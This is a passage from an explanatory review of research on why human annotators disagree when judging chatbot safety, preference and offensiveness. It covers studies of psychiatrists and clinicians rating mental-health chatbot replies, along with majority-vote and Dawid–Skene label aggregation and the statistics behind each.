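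Both examples could easily be due to chance. The rule behind the cough example combines four concepts, and 54 concepts allow 1,431 pairs and 24,804 triples. With only 350 conversations, an algorithm can easily find a combination that fits one odd case. The researchers checked that a group's distinctive rules tended to apply to the conversations on which that group differed from others, but if they fitted the rules to the same conversations, some success was guaranteed. The shuffling test that Prabhakaran and colleagues used would help check whether the results are due to chance.

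The researchers compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority label. Most groups had some rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the majority had passed. A model trained on majority labels would not learn these objections. The distinctive rules explained less of the disagreement for women, Generation Z, White raters and college graduates, who were the largest groups in their categories and so had the most influence on the majority label.

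Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's list. But a rule can only make a text count as less safe, so adding rules could only make the policy stricter, and a group that thought the majority too strict would have no influence. The same restriction makes it hard to represent a rater who excuses a harmful conversation because the chatbot corrects the user.

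Another weakness is how the method codes concepts. The researchers wanted the concepts to record facts about a text and leave interpretation to the annotators' rules, but several DICES concepts, such as "manipulative or coordinated misinformation" and "model: kind and empathetic", are judgements. A small language model (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) made those judgements for every conversation. If it missed a deflection that a rater had objected to, the algorithm would attribute the rater's label to some other concept.

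### Why people prefer different replies

Annotators who compare chatbot replies often follow their own taste, so the causes of their disagreements look different. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of replies, and in HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each reply for helpfulness from 1 to 5. In 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, annotators preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight.

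The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. The table gives the share of divided pairs with each cause. The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The request allows different interpretations | Asked to act as a database server, one reply introduces itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
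| Style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | More or less technical accounts of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
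| Refusals | Ability | One reply claims that a garbled sum can't be solved | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies and one refuses | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | Two responses to a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other faults in the replies | Two wrong methods for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

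Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence more than 75% of disagreements. The "errors" class doesn't measure annotator error directly, because it covers faults in the replies that annotators may have missed or judged with different severity.

The conclusion about taste seems too strong. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the replies, not by asking the annotators or having them label the pairs again. Almost any two replies differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a stylistic reason will usually find one. The researchers drew their list only from pairs that divided the annotators, and unanimous pairs might have shown similar differences in style. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their earlier choices, so at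 least some splits that look like differences in taste probably come from annotators being inconsistent.

The shares are also approximate. Three of the researchers tested the list on 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed on the causes with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Even with 100 pairs, a share of 20% is uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction.

Whether a disagreement over the length of a reply is a matter of taste also depends on the guidelines. If a company told annotators to choose the shorter of two equally accurate replies, an annotator who chose the longer one would be making a mistake.

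### What reward models do with divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to see how they handled divided pairs. Most were InstructGPT-style models, which predict how likely a person is to prefer one reply to the other. The researchers trained them on either the majority label for each pair or every individual label. The table shows the average probability that the models gave to the reply they rated higher.

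| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most people called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Annotators divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

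The models were about as confident on divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed. This is unsurprising for models trained on majority labels, because a three-to-one split and a unanimous vote produce the same training example. Training on all the labels made the models less confident overall but did little to separate divided pairs from the rest.

Another drawback of giving each reply a single score is that equal scores could mean either that everybody finds two replies equally good, or that half the annotators love one and half love the other. The researchers therefore trained models that predict a range of scores for each reply. They measured how well each model could distinguish divided pairs from those with high agreement, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The single-score models got 0.44 to 0.49. The best model that predicted a range got 0.615 on MultiPref, and on HelpSteer2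 a model that predicted how many people would give each score from 1 to 5 got 0.648. These models predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the single-score ones. The improvement is modest, since a model with a score of 0.648 would rank a random divided pair as more divisive than a random high-agreement pair only about 65% of the time.

Language models that judge replies in place of people had a similar problem. One judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. Of the 50 most divisive prompts that the researchers found in the WildBench benchmark, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the reply that complied every time. A chatbot told to refuse whenever some people would want a refusal would therefore lose points for following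 its developer's policy.

### Offensive tweets

In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (2023), Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues studied why people disagreed about whether tweets on Covid-19, American elections and the Black Lives Matter movement were offensive. Five crowd workers had labelled each tweet, and a linguist then assigned a cause to the disagreement on each of 2,574 tweets that the workers had not labelled unanimously.

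| Main cause | Split 3–2 | Split 4–1 | Share of all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity, such as political views or attitudes to swearing | 996 | 703 | 66% |
| Ambiguity, such as sarcasm, metaphor or reported speech | 302 | 201 | 20% |
| Missing information, such as a tweet cut from a longer thread | 218 | 142 | 14% |
| Sloppy annotation | 2 | 10 | 0.5% |

Here, the ambiguity is in the tweet rather than the guidelines. Annotators who interpret the rule the same way can still disagree because of sarcasm, and rewriting the rule won't necessarily help them. Missing information also led the HealthBench physicians to disagree.

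The tiny share of sloppy annotation may be too low. The original project had strict quality control, so it probably did have few careless workers. But the linguist could recognise a slip only when a label was plainly absurd, as when someone marked a tweet about art across the world as offensive. If each worker slipped on 5% of tweets at random, about 20% of the tweets that would otherwise be unanimous would split four to one. Nobody had recorded the workers' politics, so the linguist inferred political bias from a tweet's topic, and a slip on a tweet about Donald Trump would look like bias.

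About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, and the table counts only the most likely one. A second linguist coded 200 of the tweets and agreed moderately with the first (kappa 0.59). Sandri and colleagues also tested whether the cause matters when training a classifier to detect offensive tweets. They added either 3–2 tweets with a particular cause, all of the 3–2 tweets, or none of them to the training data. On each type of test tweet, the scores differed by less than two points out of 100.

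### Ways to tell the causes apart

Asking annotators to label the same items again, which measures intra-annotator agreement, is a good way to expose random slips. If B marks the deflection unsafe twice, a few weeks apart, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But people can repeat a misunderstanding as consistently as a sincere belief, so relabelling won't show whether B has misread the task.

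Asking annotators for their reasons should catch many misunderstandings. For example, an annotator who explains a label by quoting the user's message has shown what they misunderstood. Oesterling and colleagues object that written reasons take a lot of extra work and are hard to compare, and that people may invent them after deciding. Psychological research supports the last point, but the team didn't test whether annotators' own reasons would have been less accurate than the fitted rules.

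Inferring rules from labels requires no extra time from annotators, but it needs many labels from each of them, ideally on the same items. The DICES raters supplied enough labels, while D3CODE participants rated only 40 comments each, which is probably too few to fit a useful list of rules.

The most direct test for an unclear rule is to rewrite it and see whether agreement rises. Röttger's experiment showed that the rise can be large when annotators get detailed guidelines. But higher agreement doesn't prove that unclear wording was the only problem, since annotators may apply a rule they think is wrong. Oesterling and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether policy changes based on their models raise agreement.

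Choosing the remedy separately for each item may also help. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen (2023) used a first round of ratings to measure ambiguity and disagreement separately, and then either added context or had people deliberate. In the most uncertain tenth of cases, ambiguity fell by 21.4% for ratings of how similar two words are and by 25.7% for ratings of toxic comments. Disagreement fell by 22.2% and 11.2% respectively. Some of this reduction may have happened anyway, because items picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time.

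A company could also ask A and B whether each reply breaks the written rule and whether they personally think it is harmful. If they disagreed about the rule, that would suggest unclear wording or a misunderstanding. If they disagreed only about the harm, the likely cause would be a difference in values. The company should ask for personal views before it shows anyone the guidelines, because in the survey of German tweets, people who had read Twitter's definition seemed to move their own opinions towards it.

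## Do expertise, training and detailed rubrics bring agreement?

Hiring experts, training them and writing more exact rules should help if annotators disagree because they misread the task or the rules are vague. Two 2026 studies did all three with mental health clinicians who judged the safety of chatbots. The clinicians hardly agreed in one study but agreed well in the other.

### Three psychiatrists and eight scales

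In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD. Four language models wrote 90 replies each, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which reply. They scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales, with a written description of each level. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, discussing the levels and practising on other replies.

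After the psychiatrists had finished, the researchers interviewed each of them about how they had worked and found three different clinical outlooks. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would encourage the user to seek help. The third stressed the user's cultural background and circumstances, which aren't available to a chatbot. The table gives each psychiatrist's average scores, labelled by outlook. On every scale 5 is the best score, so a 5 for severity of harm means the psychiatrist foresaw no harm.

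| Scale | ICC | Alpha | Safety-first | Help-seeking | Cultural context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
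| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, which counts as poor under Cicchetti's guidelines. Any two of the psychiatrists gave the same score only about a third of the time.

The gaps were usually small, though. The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of a reply's three scores from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The averages for the different kinds of risk ran from 0.46 to 0.60, so a typical reply had one or two psychiatrists a point away from the others. An ICC can be very low even when gaps are small, because it compares them with the real differences between replies. On the two harm scales, most scores were near the top, which left few real differences to detect.

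### How much of this is strictness?

The most extreme result is the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries, the scale that measures how clearly a reply explains a chatbot's limits and advises professional help. Jafari and colleagues interpret it to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low, but a negative alpha doesn't show that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders. If one rater gave every reply a 4, another a 3 and another a 2, alpha would be −0.5, although no rater had ranked any reply above another. The actual scores were close to this pattern, as the cultural-context psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), while the safety-first psychiatrist spread scores over 3, 4 and 5.

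The same fact weakens another of the paper's figures. The cultural-context psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where the safety-first psychiatrist gave a 4. This is weak evidence of a direct clash, because someone who gives a 2 to 92% of all replies will do so in about 92% of any group of them.

The paper reports only the ICC for absolute agreement, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of the consistency version, which ignores overall strictness:

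consistency ICC = ICC × (1 + *V*(raters) / *V*(own))

Here *V*(own) is the average variance of each rater's own scores. For boundaries, the three averages give a *V*(raters) of 0.82, and the published counts imply that *V*(own) is at least about 0.32. Consistency is therefore at most about 0.31, compared with 0.087 for absolute agreement. More than half of the variation in scores on this scale probably came from differences between the psychiatrists' averages.

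Differences in strictness explain less of the disagreement on other scales. The psychiatrists' averages for active listening were so close that consistency can't be above about 0.37. For empathy, consistency might be around 0.4 if each psychiatrist's scores typically varied by 0.6 or 0.7 points. Subtracting each rater's average before using the scores would therefore fix much of the problem with boundaries, but the scores on most scales would still be unreliable.

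One correction per rater wouldn't be enough either, because no rater was strict on every criterion. The cultural-context psychiatrist gave the lowest scores for boundaries and empathy but the highest for both kinds of harm. Jafari and colleagues take this as a sign of a coherent outlook in which replies seem both more harmful and less therapeutic. But their explanation treats a high harm score as meaning more harm, while in their rubric 5 is the safest score. Read according to the rubric, the scores mean that this psychiatrist considered the replies safer than the other raters did, but still found them lacking in empathy and clear limits. That view is possible, but it differs from the one the paper describes.

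The psychiatrists' scores on some scales were also strongly correlated. The correlation between the severity and the likelihood of harm was 0.91. For the help-seeking psychiatrist, the correlation between empathy and boundaries was 0.90, which suggests that one overall impression decided both scores. The eight scales may therefore have measured fewer than eight distinct qualities.

### Did suicide divide them most?

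According to the paper's abstract, replies about suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other category. But in the paper's table, disagreement is slightly higher for replies that reinforce hallucinations (0.602) than for those about suicidal thoughts (0.598) or self-harm (0.566). It is 0.564 for replies that go along with delusions and lowest, at 0.461, for replies that punish behaviour typical of ADHD.

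A difference of 0.004 is negligible, so the fairest reading is that suicide, self-harm and psychosis all divided the psychiatrists more than the other subjects did. The researchers found a significant gap between suicide and ADHD (p = 0.022), but it is only 0.137 of a point, and these are two of the more extreme of ten categories. The evidence from individual replies better supports their concern, since seven of the ten replies that divided the psychiatrists most were about suicide or self-harm.

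### Clinical outlook or unclear rubric?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about principles and that better measurement can't remove it. Their main example is boundaries. The cultural-context psychiatrist gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The safety-first psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

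These are real differences of opinion about what a chatbot owes its users, but the rubric also left room for both ratings. Level 4 is for replies that clearly state the chatbot's role and recommend professional care where needed. Level 2 is for replies that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that recommends a doctor, says nothing about being an AI and doesn't diagnose anyone fits neither level. The safety-first psychiatrist could rate it 4 because it recommends a doctor, and the cultural-context psychiatrist could rate it 2 because it lacks a disclaimer. In the terms used by Oesterling and colleagues, this looks like policy ambiguity as well as value pluralism, and the psychiatrists evidently didn't notice the ambiguity in 90 minutes of discussion.

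The interviews don't show which mattered more. Each outlook belongs to one person, so the study can't separate a cultural orientation from that psychiatrist's own habits. The psychiatrists described their reasoning after they had rated the replies, and they rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have given the same scores again. The researchers present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, and ask others to repeat it with more experts.

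Weak evidence suggests that this disagreement isn't limited to these three. According to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, the team polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, and they split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The article gives no counts and doesn't explain how the team chose the examples. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across diagnoses.

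### Six clinicians and thirty questions

The other study, *VERA-MH* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), reached an alpha of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Spring Health, a mental health company, built it and paid for the study. Six of the company's clinicians rated 90 conversations between a chatbot and a language model that played the user. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot they were reading.

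The clinicians filled in a form instead of giving scores. Its 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had given a crisis resource when one was needed, covered five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, supporting the user, and respecting the limits of AI. For each dimension, the most serious fault the clinician found determined which of four labels applied: best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

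All three clinicians gave the same label in 74.7% of the 450 cases, and two of them agreed in all but one of the rest. On average, any two clinicians agreed in about 83% of cases. The form's design could inflate this figure. If a clinician finds no sign of risk in the conversation, the other four dimensions automatically become "not relevant", so one shared decision can produce five matching labels. However, alpha hardly changed when the researchers removed such cases.

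The form also has a drawback. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common pair of labels was the two extremes, best practice and high potential for harm (27.5% of disagreements). One item can move a label from the top to the bottom. If two clinicians differ only on whether a chatbot should have given a crisis number, their labels for guiding the user to care may be as far apart as possible. On a five-point scale, the same difference might have been a single point. Bentley and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that it may undermine what the labels are supposed to measure.

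### What differed between the studies

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Subject | Ten kinds of risk, from psychosis to ADHD | Suicide risk only |
| Question | How good is the reply on eight broad scales? | Did the chatbot do these specific things? |
| Possible answers | Five ordered levels | Four labels, which the items decide |
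| Raters | Three psychiatrists, on every reply | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists, three per conversation |
| Employer | Not shared, as far as the paper reports | One company, which built the rubric |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Pooled alpha | 0.147 | 0.77 |

Any of these differences could explain the gap. Raters agree more easily about what a chatbot did than about how warm it was. A whole conversation also gives them more context than one reply, and the Twitch annotators who could read the preceding chat agreed much more often about which rule a comment had broken. Clinicians at one company learn the same procedures for patients at risk, which Bentley and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated their result. The conversations also varied more in quality, which gave the clinicians more real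 differences to agree about. About a third of the labels were best practice and nearly a quarter were high potential for harm.

Because all of these things changed at once, the two studies can't show which of them mattered. In another paper titled *VERA-MH*, which describes the design of the test, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) say that the step-by-step form with yes-or-no questions made clinicians more consistent with one another. They cite the validation study for this, but that study's alpha of 0.77 comes from clinicians who all used the form, so there is no comparison with clinicians who didn't.

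Yes-or-no questions evidently aren't enough by themselves to bring agreement. The HealthBench physicians also judged replies against specific criteria, and their kappa was only about 0.36. Many of those criteria call for judgement, such as whether a reply sought enough context, and the physicians didn't share an employer or get feedback every 30 conversations.

Feedback is just as hard to assess. In the VERA-MH study, alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after all 90. Agreement didn't rise with feedback, although feedback may have prevented a larger fall. The journal version of the study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026), reports that each set of 30 came from a different chatbot, so the small decline could reflect the chatbots rather than the raters.

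An experiment could separate these explanations fairly easily, because Jafari's team has released its replies and ratings. Researchers could have a new group of clinicians judge the same replies, with a randomly chosen half using the eight scales and the other half using a form of specific items. They could separately randomize which clinicians get regular feedback.

### Making annotators name the rule

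A more demanding approach is to have annotators record which guideline they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) compared this guideline-centred method with ordinary labelling. The task was to classify 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective, using 12 guidelines. Two annotators labelled the sentences in the usual way. Two others, who never saw the labels, chose the guidelines that applied to each sentence, and the researchers converted their choices into labels.

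| | Ordinary pair | Guideline pair |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha for the labels, first 100 sentences | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Alpha for the labels, second 100 sentences | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Alpha for the guidelines chosen | Not recorded | 0.29, then 0.39 |
| Time per 100 sentences | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

The method took two and a half times as long and did not raise agreement. The slightly lower alphas could be due to who was in which pair, since each group had only two people. The method is more useful for showing whether people who agree on a label also rely on the same guidelines. The guideline pair chose different guidelines for 115 of the 200 sentences but still gave the same label to 66 of those (57%). In total, they agreed on the label for 151 sentences, and for 44% of these they had relied on different guidelines. An ordinary agreement score would count all 151 as successes.

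Some of these differences are harmless, since a sentence can be subjective for two reasons at once. But if a manager later changes a rule, the two annotators will disagree about sentences they had agreed on. The ordinary pair also reported consulting the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and otherwise relying on their own criteria, so their higher alpha may come partly from a shared sense of what "subjective" means.

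### Length, examples and training

Project managers often want to know whether to make changes such as writing longer guidelines, adding more examples or training annotators for another day. The evidence covered so far isn't enough to decide, because no study changed only one of these things. Röttger's full guidelines differed from the short definition in several ways at once, and the study of learners' mistakes had no comparison pair who worked without discussions.

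If experts discuss examples in training until they agree, their later ratings may measure how well they have adapted to one another instead of what each of them thinks as a clinician. Jafari and colleagues give this as their reason for stopping training at 90 minutes. Such adaptation would spoil a study of how psychiatrists differ, but it suits a company with a single policy, as long as the raters adapt to the policy and not to the most confident rater.

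### A better label or a narrower question?

The VERA-MH rubric has a rule on the point that split Jafari's psychiatrists. A chatbot that doesn't tell users it is an AI, or remind them of it, counts as suboptimal with low potential for harm. Under this rule, the safety-first and the cultural-context psychiatrist could give the same reply the same label because they agree that the reminder is missing, even if they still disagree about whether it matters.

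For some purposes this is an improvement. A developer who learns that a chatbot left out a crisis number in a fifth of risky conversations knows what to fix, while an average empathy score of 3.6 gives little guidance. Belli and colleagues chose a narrow scope for this reason. They admit that clinicians have not yet agreed on what a chatbot should do, so the people who wrote the items made the contested choices in advance.

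Results from language models support the same conclusion. GPT-4o, using the same form, had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority label, about as close as the clinicians were to one another. The model may have learned much clinical knowledge from its training data, but we would also expect this result if the form removed much of the need for clinical judgement.

A narrow question can leave out what matters to the people it is meant to protect. None of the five dimensions covers whether a reply suits the user's culture, which was one psychiatrist's chief concern. The help-seeking psychiatrist told Jafari's team, "There's no blood test for a good response," and neither study has data on what happened to real users, because both used invented ones.

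Bentley and colleagues propose having clinicians from outside the company use the form, which would test whether the agreement depends on a shared employer. A more informative test would have outside clinicians read the same conversations without the form and mark any that would worry them as clinicians. If they often marked conversations that had been rated as best practice on the form, the alpha of 0.77 would mostly measure how clearly the items were written.

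## What is lost when several labels are merged into one?

Bentley's team used the majority label of its three clinicians when it needed a single answer to compare with GPT-4o's. Many projects merge labels this way because it is simpler to train a classifier or score a benchmark with one label per item. Researchers call this aggregation, and the main methods are majority vote, averaging and statistical models that estimate a hidden correct label.

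### Majority vote and averaging

Klie and colleagues define a majority vote as giving an item the label that at least half of its annotators chose. Some projects have a person decide ties. Every annotator's label counts equally, however reliable the annotator is.

Majority voting works well when annotators make independent mistakes. If each of three annotators labels 80% of items correctly, their majority will be right about 90% of the time, and a majority of nine will be right 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which also implies that collecting more labels makes the wrong answer more likely to win on items that each annotator will probably get wrong. If each has only a 40% chance of labelling an item correctly, a majority of nine will be right just 27% of the time.

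Projects that collect scores usually average them, often after removing some. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's preference data, for which three to five people scored each pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points. They then averaged the three scores and rounded the result. Suppose five people give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The researchers keep 1, 2 and 2, which gives a final score of 2. The data no longer show that two people clearly preferred the first reply, and the pair looks the same as one that all five scored 2.

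The finished data have a weighted kappa of 0.89 (a version of kappa that counts large gaps more heavily than small ones), but this is very weak evidence of how far the annotators originally agreed. Wang and colleagues credit the figure partly to the filtering, which could account for nearly all of it. Suppose five annotators chose among the six scores at random. At least three would favour the same reply, so their scores would be within two points of one another and the researchers would never discard the pair. The scores the researchers kept would have a calculated weighted kappa of about 0.89, or about 0.83 with three random annotators per pair. The real annotators were clearly not guessing, since reward models trained on their labels beat earlier ones by about ten percentage points on two benchmarks.

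### Estimating a hidden correct label

Majority vote cannot discount careless annotators. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a method that gives careless annotators less weight. They were working on patient records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Their method, the classic latent-truth model, assumes that each item has one hidden correct label and that each annotator has fixed chances of getting each kind of item wrong.

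The difficulty is that nobody can measure annotators' errors without knowing the correct labels, or find the correct labels without knowing whom to trust. The algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two:

1. Guess the true label of every item, typically from the share of annotators who chose each label.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and estimate how common each label is and how often each annotator gets it wrong. If 100 items are provisionally safe and B marked 40 of them unsafe, B's estimated chance of passing a safe item is 60%.
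3. Use the error rates to estimate the labels again. Annotators with low error rates now have more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the chance that an item's true label is *k* is proportional to

π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*, *y*₁) × θ₂(*k*, *y*₂) × …

where π(*k*) is the share of all items with label *k*, *y*₁ is the first annotator's label, and θ₁(*k*, *y*₁) is the probability that this annotator gives that label when the truth is *k*. Dividing by the total over all the labels turns these products into probabilities.

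Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, explain how such a model differs from a weighted vote. An annotator who marks 90% of items safe without reading them has no effect on the result, because each of their labels is as likely on a safe item as on an unsafe one. An annotator who reads the items but has a strong bias can still be informative. If they call nearly everything safe but mark one reply unsafe, that label is good evidence that the reply is unsafe.

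In a test of the model on word meanings, up to 25 crowd workers chose the dictionary sense of a word in each sentence. For most sentences the model gave one sense a high probability, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The crowd workers' labels cost less than half as much as those of the trained annotators.

### The deflection case

In the earlier example, a chatbot answers a dangerous claim about antidepressants by asking about the weekend. Annotator A marks the reply safe, and B marks it unsafe. The company adds a third annotator, C, who also marks it unsafe, so the majority label is unsafe.

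Suppose the company uses the latent-truth model instead. About 30% of the items in its dataset are unsafe, and each annotator catches 90% of those. The result depends on how often the annotators label safe items as safe.

| | All three pass 90% of safe items | A passes 90%, B and C pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for "unsafe" | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0243 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0243 |
| Weight for "safe" | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0063 | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.1008 |
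| Chance that the reply is unsafe | 0.0243 / 0.0306 = 79% | 0.0243 / 0.1251 = 19% |

In the first case, the model agrees with the majority. In the second, the final label is "safe", although two of the three annotators chose a different label.

B and C could easily get an estimated pass rate of 60% without being careless. Suppose that one in four of the company's annotators reads "endorse" as they do, that each item goes to three annotators at random, and that a third of the items other people consider safe are deflections. The strict readers are outnumbered on most deflections, so the provisional label is safe and the algorithm counts their "unsafe" as a mistake. B and C pass 90% of the other safe items and none of the deflections, which gives 60% overall. They happen to be in the majority on this reply, but the algorithm overrides their votes because it has treated their consistent reading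 of the rule as error on the other deflections.

The majority vote has a different fault here, because a deflection's label would depend only on who was assigned to it. Under the same assumptions, strict readers would outnumber the others on about 16% of deflections, so those would be labelled unsafe and the rest safe. The latent-truth model would probably label all of them safe. A company that wants consistent labels might prefer that, but nobody there has decided that deflections are acceptable. If most of its annotators had read the rule as B does, the model could just as easily have counted A's labels as errors.

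### When annotators share a mistake

The multiplication in step 3 treats each annotator's label as separate evidence. If B and C trained together and always give the same answer, C's label adds nothing to B's. The labels in the first column of the table would then amount to one "unsafe" and one "safe", which gives the reply a 30% chance of being unsafe, but the model would still calculate 79%.

This may help to explain a result in Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*. They tested whether the confidence attached to merged labels is accurate, meaning that labels with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Across 39 datasets with human labels, the Dawid–Skene model was generally overconfident. Majority vote was underconfident when the share of votes was used as the confidence. We would expect this from reasonably accurate annotators,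 since two votes out of three is only 67%, while the chance in the first column is 79%.

Although the Dawid–Skene model is overconfident, its confidence was closer to its accuracy than majority vote's was on one set of 800 sentence pairs with ten human judgments each. The average gap was 6.8 percentage points for Dawid–Skene and 16.9 for majority vote. Singer and colleagues also got smaller gaps by averaging the two methods' probabilities and rescaling them using items with known labels. All of these tests count a merged label as right if it matches the dataset's reference label, which may be open to dispute in the datasets about toxicity.

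The 79% is the model's confidence that the one true label is unsafe, not the share of people who would call the reply unsafe. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) makes this distinction and points out that models that assume a single true label must treat every disagreement as somebody's mistake.

### Whose labels disappear

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority labels represent individual annotators. They used three datasets that had kept individual labels, on hate speech (18 annotators), sentiment (1,481) and emotions (82). For each annotator, they calculated Cohen's kappa between their labels and the majority labels on the same items.

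For joy, the majority label represented most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority, and about a third of the sentiment annotators also agreed very little with it. The true agreement is probably lower, because each annotator's own label counted towards the majority. However, the emotion annotators had 28 emotions to choose from, so disgust was probably rare, which tends to lower kappa. The researchers accept that some of the annotators with low agreement may also have been careless.

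They then compared demographic groups in the sentiment data, the only one of the three sets for which they had annotators' backgrounds.

| Group | Average kappa with the majority label |
|---|---|
| White | 0.42 |
| Black | 0.37 |
| Moderate | 0.42 |
| Conservative | 0.40 |
| Liberal | 0.38 |

Only the gap between White and Black annotators was statistically significant (p = 0.03); the gap between men and women was not. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26). By a rough calculation, a randomly chosen White annotator would agree with the majority more closely than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55% of the time. The reported test appears to cover about 2,390 scores, although the dataset has 1,481 annotators. If the analysis counted some people more than once, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

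This gap is too little evidence for Munir and colleagues to call majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". It better supports the conclusion that majority labels represent some individuals far worse than others. A study of demographic groups would miss most of those people. Oesterling and colleagues found in the DICES dataset that merging labels can also hide the objections of whole groups.

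Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset creators publish each annotator's labels, preferably anonymised, and describe how they recruited and selected annotators. They also recommend publishing annotators' demographic information when creators can do so responsibly. Some datasets publish only the percentage of annotators who chose each label. Those percentages would show that two out of three people objected to the deflection, but not that B and C object to every deflection. They would also prevent anyone from estimating individual error rates, because the Dawid–Skene method requires knowing which labels came from the same person.

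### When the target of a comment is outvoted

A majority vote is most doubtful when a text is about a group that makes up a small part of the annotator pool. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that members of the group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms them, because they know the context and would suffer the harm.

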